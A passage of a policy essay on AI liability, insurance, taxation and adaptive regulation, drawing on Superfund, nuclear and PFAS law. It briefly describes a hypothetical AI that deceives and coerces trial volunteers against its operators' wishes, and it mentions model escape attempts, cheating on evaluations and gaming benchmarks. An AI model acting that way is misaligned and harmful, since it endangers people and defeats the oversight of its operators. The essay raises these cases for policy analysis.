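But clean-up has been slow. The Daily Climate's *love canal* reports that 40 years after the law passed, officials considered only 35 of New Jersey's roughly 150 sites adequately cleaned up. Much of the money also went on arguments about who should pay. The research organisation RAND found that in 1989 insurers spent 88 percent of their Superfund outlays on lawyers and other costs of settling disputes, compared with 21 percent for a group of very large industrial companies. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi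 calculated that most of the clean-ups they studied would cost more than $100 million per cancer case prevented.

Retroactive liability raises money from the companies that caused the contamination, but it could not have deterred them, because nobody in 1950 could respond to a law passed in 1980. The law deters careless disposal now because companies expect to pay for any waste they send away, so they choose disposal sites with more care. A legislature that wants liability to make AI developers careful would therefore have to announce the rule before an accident happens.

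### A firm that cannot pay

Bankrupt polluters caused problems at Superfund sites, and the possibility of bankruptcy also changes how companies behave before any harm occurs. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company can lose only the $100 million, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without, or spend too little on safety.

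Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $500 million a year in expected harm. But a firm with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million a year. Even under perfectly enforced strict liability, the firm would not spend $200 million to save $50 million. Only a firm with more than $40 billion to lose would take the precaution.

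The rule of negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, does slightly better here. If a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing. The saving is then 1 percent of the firm's assets, so assets of $20 billion are enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Shavell proved that this advantage holds in general. But it depends on the court knowing which precaution the firm should have taken. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may run a dangerous business on too large a scale.

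Firms can also arrange to have few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest experiments into a subsidiary, if courts did not hold the parent company liable for the subsidiary's debts.

### Cover before the activity starts

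One solution is financial assurance, which requires a firm to have money, insurance or a bond before it may begin operating. Operators of American hazardous-waste sites must show that they can pay to close their sites, and must have liability cover of at least $1 million for each sudden accident. Landfill operators need another $3 million of cover for each slow leak.

Firms with too few assets rarely buy this much insurance voluntarily. In another of Shavell's examples, someone has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of damage. If he bought full cover, 70 percent of his premium would go toward losses he would never have paid himself.

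Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed laws that require a firm's assets and insurance together to reach a set amount. If the law requires $50 billion, the firm with $10 billion in assets must buy $40 billion of insurance. At a fair price, the premium is 1 percent of that, or $400 million a year. The precaution halves the premium, saving the firm $200 million, and reduces the expected loss of its own assets by $50 million, as before. The total gain of $250 million exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the firm takes it.

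This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the insurer charges $400 million either way, and the firm gains at most $50 million from being careful. The firm's incentive is even slightly weaker than it would be without insurance, because paying the premium leaves it with fewer assets to lose. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring firms to have enough assets of their own. But an asset requirement of $50 billion would exclude smaller firms whose work is worth more than the harm it is likely to do.

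### Four ways to charge for AI

Charging AI developers for harm is difficult for three reasons. There is no agreed figure for the damage, as METR's three scores for a single model suggest. Several companies usually contribute to what an AI system does. The worst accidents might leave no court to hear the case or no one able to pay. The main proposals handle these problems differently.

| Proposal | No agreed damage figure | Unclear who caused the harm | No court or payer left |
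|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with punitive damages | A jury has to estimate it | The victim must still prove the cause | Works only if smaller incidents come first |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer estimates the risk | The law names who must buy it | Makes firms pay in advance, but only for claims an insurer could face |
| Nuclear-style pool and cap | The cap replaces an estimate | The operator pays | Covers nothing above the cap |
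| Tax | The legislature has to guess | Nobody has to prove it | The state collects before any harm |

### Punishing the near miss

Gabriel Weil, the lawyer who compared developers to keepers of dangerous animals, has the most detailed proposal. In the magazine Noema, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. Compensating for those deaths would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to guard against an even higher toll. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes making developers pay damages for such a catastrophe earlier, when a smaller incident reveals that it could have happened.

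He first wants strict liability, because victims would struggle to show what a careful developer should have done. Under current American law, they cannot simply argue that the developer should not have released the system. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and could add the training and use of unpredictable AI systems to the list.

The second part is punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI system in charge of a clinical trial that cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. Some fall ill and sue. The system has turned out to pursue its goal against its operators' wishes, and with other goals the result might have been far worse. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for each victim's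 award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how far precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries. EP is 1 if measures that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent.

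If all the harm from the $100 billion accident described earlier is uncompensable, N is $1 billion a year. Suppose an incident like the one in the trial has a 20 percent chance of happening each year and would injure ten patients at $2 million each. CT is then 20 percent of $20 million, or $4 million. If all injuries are equally related to the catastrophe, each patient receives $1 billion × 2/4, or $500 million, and the ten awards total $5 billion. The developer expects to pay that one year in five, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm. A precaution that halved both risks would save $500 million a year, so the developer would buy it if it cost less than that.

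Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would undo this. With CT at $20 million, the awards would total $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million a year. The precaution would save the developer about $150 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Juries would have to use the harm expected at the time of release, as Weil's own definition of CT requires.

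The awards could also bankrupt the developer again if such incidents are rare. With a 5 percent chance of an incident each year, the awards would have to total $20 billion, and a developer with $10 billion could pay only half. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly where companies expect few warning incidents, and recommends compulsory insurance partly for this reason.

Commenters on his proposal also worried that a developer might prevent small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. He replies that preventing some injuries would not reduce the punitive damages, because the remaining victims would divide the same amount. But a company that prevented every small incident would pay no punitive damages, and the public would have no warning.

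N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests adding up the risk from each possible route to a catastrophe, using capability evaluations to estimate how likely the system is to be able to take that route and how likely it would be to do so. His example is a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, a figure close to those American agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people count as $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. If one expert put the chance ten times higher and another ten times lower, the jury would be choosing between $800 billion and $8 billion. Weil believes that jurors could pick a figure within the range a reasonable person might have reached, but with a range this wide, their choice could determine whether the company survives.

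American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages would seldom be lawful at ten or more times the compensation. Each patient in the example would receive 250 times their compensation. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts, but a legislature cannot simply overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability is a stopgap until regulation arrives. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know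 their models better than officials do, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Shavell's formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* implies that using both is generally best. That seems right for AI, with liability covering the many accidents a developer can pay for and direct rules covering those it can't.

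### Insurers and the nuclear pool

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could then train or release a model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford. This would help most when a company's managers underestimate the danger, because an insurer with its own money at stake would also have to accept the risk.

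But an insurer also ignores some harms. It has no reason to distinguish an accident that costs exactly the policy limit from one that costs a thousand times as much. No one would be left to file a claim after human extinction, so a profit-seeking insurer would add nothing to the premium for that risk. Nuclear power had a milder version of this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause.

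Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to address liability for nuclear accidents. Each reactor site now has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, although Congress has promised to consider further help. The operator's insurance and the owners' contributions compensate victims even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

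Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on this system for AI. They argue that the cap made costs predictable enough for companies to invest, and that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification by a federal body and document their safety work thoroughly. They add that a nuclear operator remains liable when its inadequate security lets outsiders cause harm. A developer whose model was stolen and used in an attack might be liable on the same principle.

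As Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident causes. After Fukushima, the Japanese government estimated compensation and decontamination at more than $100 billion, several times the American limit. In the example of the $100 billion accident, a $16 billion cap would reduce the precaution's value to $80 million even for a very rich company, and the company would not take it. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing an expensive reactor and inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If AI liability were capped with no similar inspectorate, the cap would weaken companies' incentive to take precautions without replacing it.

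The shared pool may be the more useful part. Five developers that each pledged $10 billion could raise the $50 billion in the example without any insurer. Each would lose money if another had an accident, so each would want the others to be careful. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects all their plants. They could share safety information easily because most sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would probably be slower to open their laboratories to each other.

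### Taxing AI

A tax avoids the judgment-proof problem because the company pays while it still has money. In the example, a perfect tax would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million for a company that took the precaution. No victim would have to sue. But the government would need to know the probability of the accident and check whether the company had taken the precaution. That is more information than it would need to tax vapour by the tonne.

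Faivre and Cen call the probability and harm of AI catastrophes "inherently speculative". For the risks of large models, they suggest taxing profits above a normal level, because this would tax the companies that gain most. They concede that the tax would not price any particular harm. A developer that took precautions would owe almost the same tax as one that didn't, so the tax would give developers little reason to take them. Superfund's tax had the same weakness, since a chemical company paid it no matter how carefully it handled its waste.

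Faivre and Cen consider lower tax rates for models that do well on safety benchmarks, which would restore some incentive to make models safer as long as companies did not train them just to score well on the benchmarks. A tax on training compute would be easy to collect but would encourage companies to stay just below any threshold. It could also discourage a hospital software company from training a model further to make it more reliable in medicine. For privacy violations and discrimination, they doubt that any tax is appropriate, because putting a price on these harms implies that a company may do as much of them as it can afford.

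Proponents' best argument for a tax on AI developers is the revenue. The 2026 federal budget gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, up to $10 million. Tobacco companies already pay fees that support the FDA's regulation of their industry, and a levy on AI developers could fund inspectors in the same way. Tax bills can also pass the US Senate with a simple majority, whereas most other bills effectively need 60 of 100 votes.

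The proposals now before American politicians have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would collect contributions from technology companies for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Both plans could spread the gains from AI more widely, but neither would charge a company more for building a more dangerous model.

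### Developer, deployer or user

Suppose a software company builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model and lets it cancel appointments. A hospital clerk gives it an ambiguous instruction, it cancels a week of chemotherapy, and a patient dies. The model's developer can blame the software company for giving the assistant too much power, the software company can blame the model, and both can blame the clerk. Kierans and colleagues note that medicine already has this problem in simpler cases, because patients struggle to show whether the doctor or the software made the mistake.

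Joint and several liability would let a family harmed by an AI system sue whichever responsible company could pay, and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. It would do little to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Weil estimates that adding defendants would increase the amount of harm that could be compensated by less than a factor of ten. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, which a job applicant whom software ranked slightly too low could rarely do.

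The law could also make the developer pay first, as nuclear law does with operators. That makes sense for accidents that come from a model's general abilities, because the developer can change the model and usually has the most money. It would be harder to defend in the case of the cancelled appointments, because the developer would have to pay for harm caused by careless customers it had never met, and might raise prices for careful customers too.

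### AI liability law at the end of 2026

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. A revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will achieve part of what the abandoned one was meant to. It treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects. If a case's complexity makes it very hard for the victim to prove the defect or its link to the injury, a court may presume either or both if they are likely enough. Several companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

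In the United States, victims mostly rely on ordinary state law and usually have to prove negligence or a product defect. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

Negligence law may be stricter than developers expect. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owners liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugboats had none. The court compared the low price of a radio with the value of the cargo. Federal guidance already suggests that developers plan how to halt a model that poses unacceptable risk, and Kierans and colleagues think a company without such a plan may be breaching its duty of care. However, the guidance is voluntary and companies can adapt it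 to their needs, so a defendant would have grounds to contest the claim.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act don't require developers to carry insurance, and insurers have been cautious about offering it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI by adding standard clauses to general business policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. In the example, $300 million of insurance would increase the precaution's value to the firm by $1.5 million a year, but the firm needs $150 million more to find it worthwhile.

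## A hazard whose capabilities grow

An insurer that covers a chemical plant can use decades of accident records, because the chemicals in the tanks behave as they always have. An insurer that covers an AI developer has records about older models, which may say little about the next one. Some people conclude that AI needs a different kind of rule. Their argument has three steps:

1. A chemical's properties are fixed, so knowledge about it accumulates and a limit, once set, stays valid.
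2. Successive AI models differ in what they can do.
3. So findings about AI models, and the limits based on them, expire.

The law professor Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) starts from a dilemma that the historian David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it, and by the time they do, too many people have an interest in keeping it as it is. Parson finds that environmental law has often escaped this dilemma, mainly where the harm travels through known flows of material or energy. For example, chemists already understand the gases in a new engine's exhaust. He puts AI in a harder group of "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities and small advances can fall outside a rule, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

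### Replacing one PFAS with another

The first premise is weaker than it seems. In 2006 EPA persuaded eight companies to phase out PFOA, the chemical in the DuPont case, by 2015. DuPont replaced it with GenX, a related compound with six carbon atoms instead of eight and an extra oxygen atom. In January 2009 EPA allowed production under an order that required the company to capture or destroy 99 percent of what the process would otherwise release. The order did not cover GenX produced as a by-product of other processes, and no drinking-water limit applied to GenX.

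Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington, North Carolina. They published their results in 2016, and most residents learned of them from a local newspaper the following year. EPA finished its toxicity assessment in 2021 and set a drinking-water limit in 2024, but announced in 2025 that it intended to withdraw the limit. So the hazard that chemical regulators face also changes, because a manufacturer can replace a restricted substance with a similar one that officials know much less about.

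A safety limit can become outdated even when the chemical stays the same. In 2016 EPA put the safe daily dose of PFOA at 20 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. In 2024, after better studies of people, it lowered the figure to 0.03 billionths, more than 600 times less. Parson finds that when scientists discovered a new way for a familiar substance to do harm, such as refrigerants damaging the ozone layer, the disputes were longer and more bitter than those over new technologies.

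PFOA was the same molecule in 2024 as when DuPont's toxicologists fed it to rats in 1961, so EPA could add new results to the old ones. A finished AI model's weights don't change either, and a test result remains true of that model when run with the same surrounding software. But the result becomes less useful as evidence about the models people are using. The Boston trial with laboratory novices was already out of date in this sense when its results appeared. The first premise should therefore be only that evidence about a chemical stays relevant, which is enough for the argument.

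The manufacturers' aims also differ. DuPont wanted a substance that helped it make Teflon, and a harmless one would have suited it. AI developers compete to make each model better at programming and science, and those same abilities would make it useful to an attacker. A new frontier model will therefore usually be more capable than the old one, whereas a substitute chemical may turn out more or less toxic than the original.

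### How fast the models change

The best-known measure of this growth is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is expressed in human working time. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released 29 months later in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or one doubling every 4.9 months on average.

Estimates of how quickly AI models' time horizons double depend on the period and the method. METR's early estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In January it estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, but in March it corrected its model, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Later estimates are around four months, including one of 4.2 months from Britain's AI Security Institute, which used tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

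By spring the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

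Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, rose even faster. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored under 1 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent when run with different software, which included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A regulator basing a limit on this test would have to decide which score to use.

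Chemical regulation moves much more slowly. Under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA first spends nine to twelve months deciding whether a chemical is a priority. If it is, the agency has three years to evaluate it, with a possible six-month extension. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has two more years to issue a final rule, which it can extend by up to two years. The table shows how many doublings would fit into this procedure.

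| Procedure | Length | Doublings at seven months each | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and rule, by the basic deadlines | 5 years | 8.6 | 15 |
| Methylene chloride, from selection for evaluation to ban | 7 years 5 months | 13 | 22 |
| GenX, from EPA's order to the drinking-water limit | 15 years 3 months | 26 | 46 |

These figures illustrate pace and are not a forecast. Fifteen doublings would turn a one-hour horizon into 32,768 hours, about 16 years of full-time work, and nobody has tested a model on a task that long. The figures also don't measure danger, since a model that can work on a program for twice as long is not twice as likely to hurt someone, and might be no more likely to. The table does show that developers would almost certainly replace a model several times before a five-year procedure aimed at it ended.

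### AI that helps to build AI

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, whereas a better solvent does little to help chemists invent the next one. No chemical regulator has had to deal with this. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure.

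METR produced a more independent estimate by examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

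In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, but even if they were right, they would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 12 and p = 0.55, the overall speedup is about 2. The remaining 45 percent of the work takes as long as before and accounts for most of the time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. If AI did that third instantly, projects would go only one and a half times as fast.

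Faster progress is also not necessarily self-sustaining. Suppose an improvement of 10 percent speeds up research enough to produce a further 5 percent, which produces another 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would level off at 20 percent. If each improvement instead led to a slightly larger one, say 10 percent, then 11, then 12.1, progress would accelerate until something else ran out, such as computing power. A doubled pace is compatible with either case, because it does not show how much further improvement each gain will bring.

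There is considerable evidence that the loop still depends on people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Narayanan describes experiments that give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two such case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than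 the trend predicted.

METR, however, saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will take over the remaining human work as smoothly as it took over the rest, and METR's results on judgement are a reason to doubt this.

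Outsiders can hardly settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times using released models, and METR's comparable figure rose to 1.9 once it included unreleased ones. A regulator who looked only at products on the market would have underestimated the pace.

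### Capability and exposure

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference that growing capability means growing risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a better model affects society only after companies build products on it, people adopt them and organisations change how they work. After Edison opened his first power station, factories took about 40 years to see most of the benefit, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. By one estimate, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They think most risks also come from deployment, so regulators have more time than the doubling rates imply.

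Exposure, in the language of chemical regulation, grows slowly even though models improve quickly, partly because of safety rules. Hospitals, for example, found that a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, although it had done well in its developer's tests. Narayanan's later measurements support this view. Over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks might succeed at the same 70 percent every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. Most companies could use only the first kind without supervision.

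A model's unreliability gives less protection against attackers, because they can try again. A model that breaks into a computer network in 30 percent of attempts has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97).

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. In one study, 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospital, even though hospitals may have been slow to buy prediction software. AI companies are the most aggressive adopters, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. The attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI had released the model to anyone, which also counts against a strict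 version of the objection.

The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them practise at scale on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the software needed, and future systems may need less. Even if so, the developer of a system that learned as fast as a teenager would still have to convince a regulator that it had learned enough.

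In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want developers to report more and governments to build their own expertise. In a passage quoted there, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

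Their objection is convincing for rules about particular uses. A requirement that hospitals test sepsis software on their own patients still works when someone releases a better model, because the hospital can run the same test again. The objection is much weaker for rules about what a developer may build or run internally, where the first exposure can come within hours of the model's completion.

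### Rules built to move

If findings about models lose their relevance quickly, the law could at least avoid making today's numbers permanent. Parson recommends controls that officials can tighten, loosen or extend as they learn more. (Slowing developers down would also give regulators time, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown.) Environmental law already has several kinds of adjustable rules.

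**Best available technology.** Regulators base some limits on what the cleanest companies in an industry achieve. For toxic air pollutants, the Clean Air Act requires existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the best 12 percent. In an industry with 50 plants, if the best six release 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 kilograms per tonne of product, the limit for all existing plants can be no higher than the average of 4. An AI law could similarly require every developer to protect its model weights as well as the best developers do.

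The method has little effect when an industry has few companies. For industries with fewer than 30 sources, the act bases the limit on the best five, so if there were only five frontier developers, the limit would be the industry average. The limit also changes only when officials recalculate it. EPA set its main wastewater rules for steam power plants in 1982 and left them largely unchanged until 2015.

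More seriously, such a standard depends on what companies can do about a hazard, not on how large the hazard has become. Suppose the best safeguard against dangerous requests improves from blocking 99 percent to blocking 99.5 percent, which halves the number that get through. If each of those requests can cause four times as much damage with a new model, the expected harm still doubles, even though every developer complies with the standard.

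A legislature can also set a limit that nobody can yet meet, an approach called technology forcing. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent within five years. The companies said this was impossible and won several delays. But they began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 and met most of the original targets by the early 1980s. The approach worked because inspectors could measure the gas at the exhaust pipe, and because the country could tolerate dirty air for a few more years. An equivalent for AI might require developers to contain a model's every escape attempt in a set of tests before they may train a larger one. Containment is easier to test than general safety, though passing would only show that the model had not escaped in those tests.

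**Capability triggers.** Under a capability trigger, a duty begins when a model can do something specific, such as break into a practice network without help. The rule keeps pace with the hazard without being revised, and more efficient training methods do not undermine it as they do a compute threshold. But the trigger has to come early enough for companies to prepare the required safeguards. If they need a year and the ability doubles every four months, it will double three times in the meantime, so the trigger should sit at an eighth of the level that officials consider dangerous. If the ability doubles every seven months, about a third would do. A regulator who assumed seven months when the true figure was four would set the trigger too high and leave companies less than the year they need.

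Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. In September METR (2026) examined whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing that model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and said explicitly that it did not check compliance with any threshold. In November Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment, quoted by Zvi, that it looked to her like Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A legal trigger would need an official with the power to settle such disagreements.

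An approval can also expire unless the producer renews it. The European Union normally approves the active ingredients of pesticides for up to ten years at first, after which the producer must apply again with up-to-date evidence. Renewal regularly returns the burden of proof to the producer, but it also creates a lot of work, and officials who fall behind tend to extend the old approval, as the EU did with the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022. An approval for a frontier model might have to expire after months, and also whenever the developer connected the model to powerful new tools. METR's ten-day test of Opus 5.5 suggests that testers could keep up with a few models, but it doesn't show that ten days is enough to find everything.

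The most direct answer to GenX is to restrict all PFAS as a class, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by switching from one to another. The argument for this is that they all contain very strong carbon-fluorine bonds, which make them or their breakdown products last so long. The drawback is that the class has more than 10,000 substances, including some that hardly anyone is exposed to and some that medicine depends on.

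AI models have no shared ingredient that explains their danger. Compute thresholds define a class by the amount of computation used in training. They miss models trained by more efficient methods, and they catch more ordinary models as training budgets grow. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), the compute used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a type of model that starts at a tenth of the threshold crosses it in about a year and a half. A class defined by abilities would fit the danger better, but it would amount to a capability trigger.

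All of these rules let officials change the law more freely without returning to the legislature, and Parson admits that this shifts power from elected politicians to experts. Courts may also resist the shift, because since 2024 American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore have to grant the power clearly. Officials could also use this freedom to weaken or remove protections. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to adjust, but it was also easy to revoke, as President Trump did in January 2025.

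Kolt and colleagues note that existing AI frameworks include procedures for changing their rules but don't specify what information should lead to a change. They think this vagueness may be useful, because nobody can foresee every development. But a legislature could be specific about some developments. For example, it could require officials to review a compute threshold within 60 days whenever a model below the threshold passes a named test that only models above it had previously passed.

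## Harm that cannot be undone

Even officials who can correct a rule quickly may not be able to undo the harm it has already allowed. Environmental treaties and statutes therefore give special weight to "irreversible" harm, usually without defining the word. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American law professor Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A loss can also be permanent but too minor to need a special principle, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth.

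Some harm is physically impossible to undo. No amount of money will bring back an extinct species or a worker who died from breathing solvent.

Other harm could be undone, but doing so would cost too much. A water company can filter PFAS out of the water it delivers to a town, but nobody is going to filter a whole river system and the soil around it. This is a matter of degree, as Sunstein notes, since people can restore even a cleared forest if they spend enough. A cheaper cleanup method could take a harm out of this category.

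Harm can also be impossible to undo because nobody survives to undo it. If an epidemic killed 99 percent of humanity, the remaining 80 million or so people might rebuild much of what they had lost. Human extinction would rule out any recovery, even if the cities, libraries and farmland were intact.

Sunstein gives two reasons for special concern about irreversible harm. An irreversible step removes choices that people might want once they know more, and money cannot replace some things, such as a species. He concedes that the second reason doesn't support any particular rule. The first is more useful to regulators because economists can put a value on the lost choices.

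### Pollutants that accumulate

A stock pollutant accumulates because it breaks down more slowly than factories release it. The amount in the environment follows a simple equation:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + E(t)

S(t) is the amount of the pollutant present at the start of year t, d is the share of it that disappears during the year, and E(t) is the amount factories add that year. Suppose factories release 100 tonnes a year for 50 years and then stop. The table compares a pollutant for which d is 90 percent with one for which d is 2 percent.

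| Time | Stock if d = 0.9 (tonnes) | Stock if d = 0.02 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years of emissions | 111 | 915 |
| After 50 years of emissions | 111 | 3,179 |
| 10 years after emissions stop | practically 0 | about 2,600 |

The fast-clearing pollutant levels off at 111 tonnes, when the amount that disappears each year equals the amount the factories add. Sulphur dioxide from chimneys clears even faster, usually within days. A regulator can wait for proof of harm before banning such a pollutant, and nearly all of it will be gone within two years of the ban. The slow-clearing pollutant is more like PCBs, an older group of industrial chemicals that stay in river mud for decades. Even after a total ban, the amount of the slow-clearing pollutant takes 34 years to halve.

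Smaller cuts may not stop the increase. If the factories halve their emissions of the slow pollutant after ten years, they still emit 50 tonnes in the following year, while only about 18 tonnes disappear. The judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, uses this effect to argue for early cuts in carbon dioxide. The stock grows each year that officials spend gathering evidence, and their successors can do little to reduce it.

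### Published model weights

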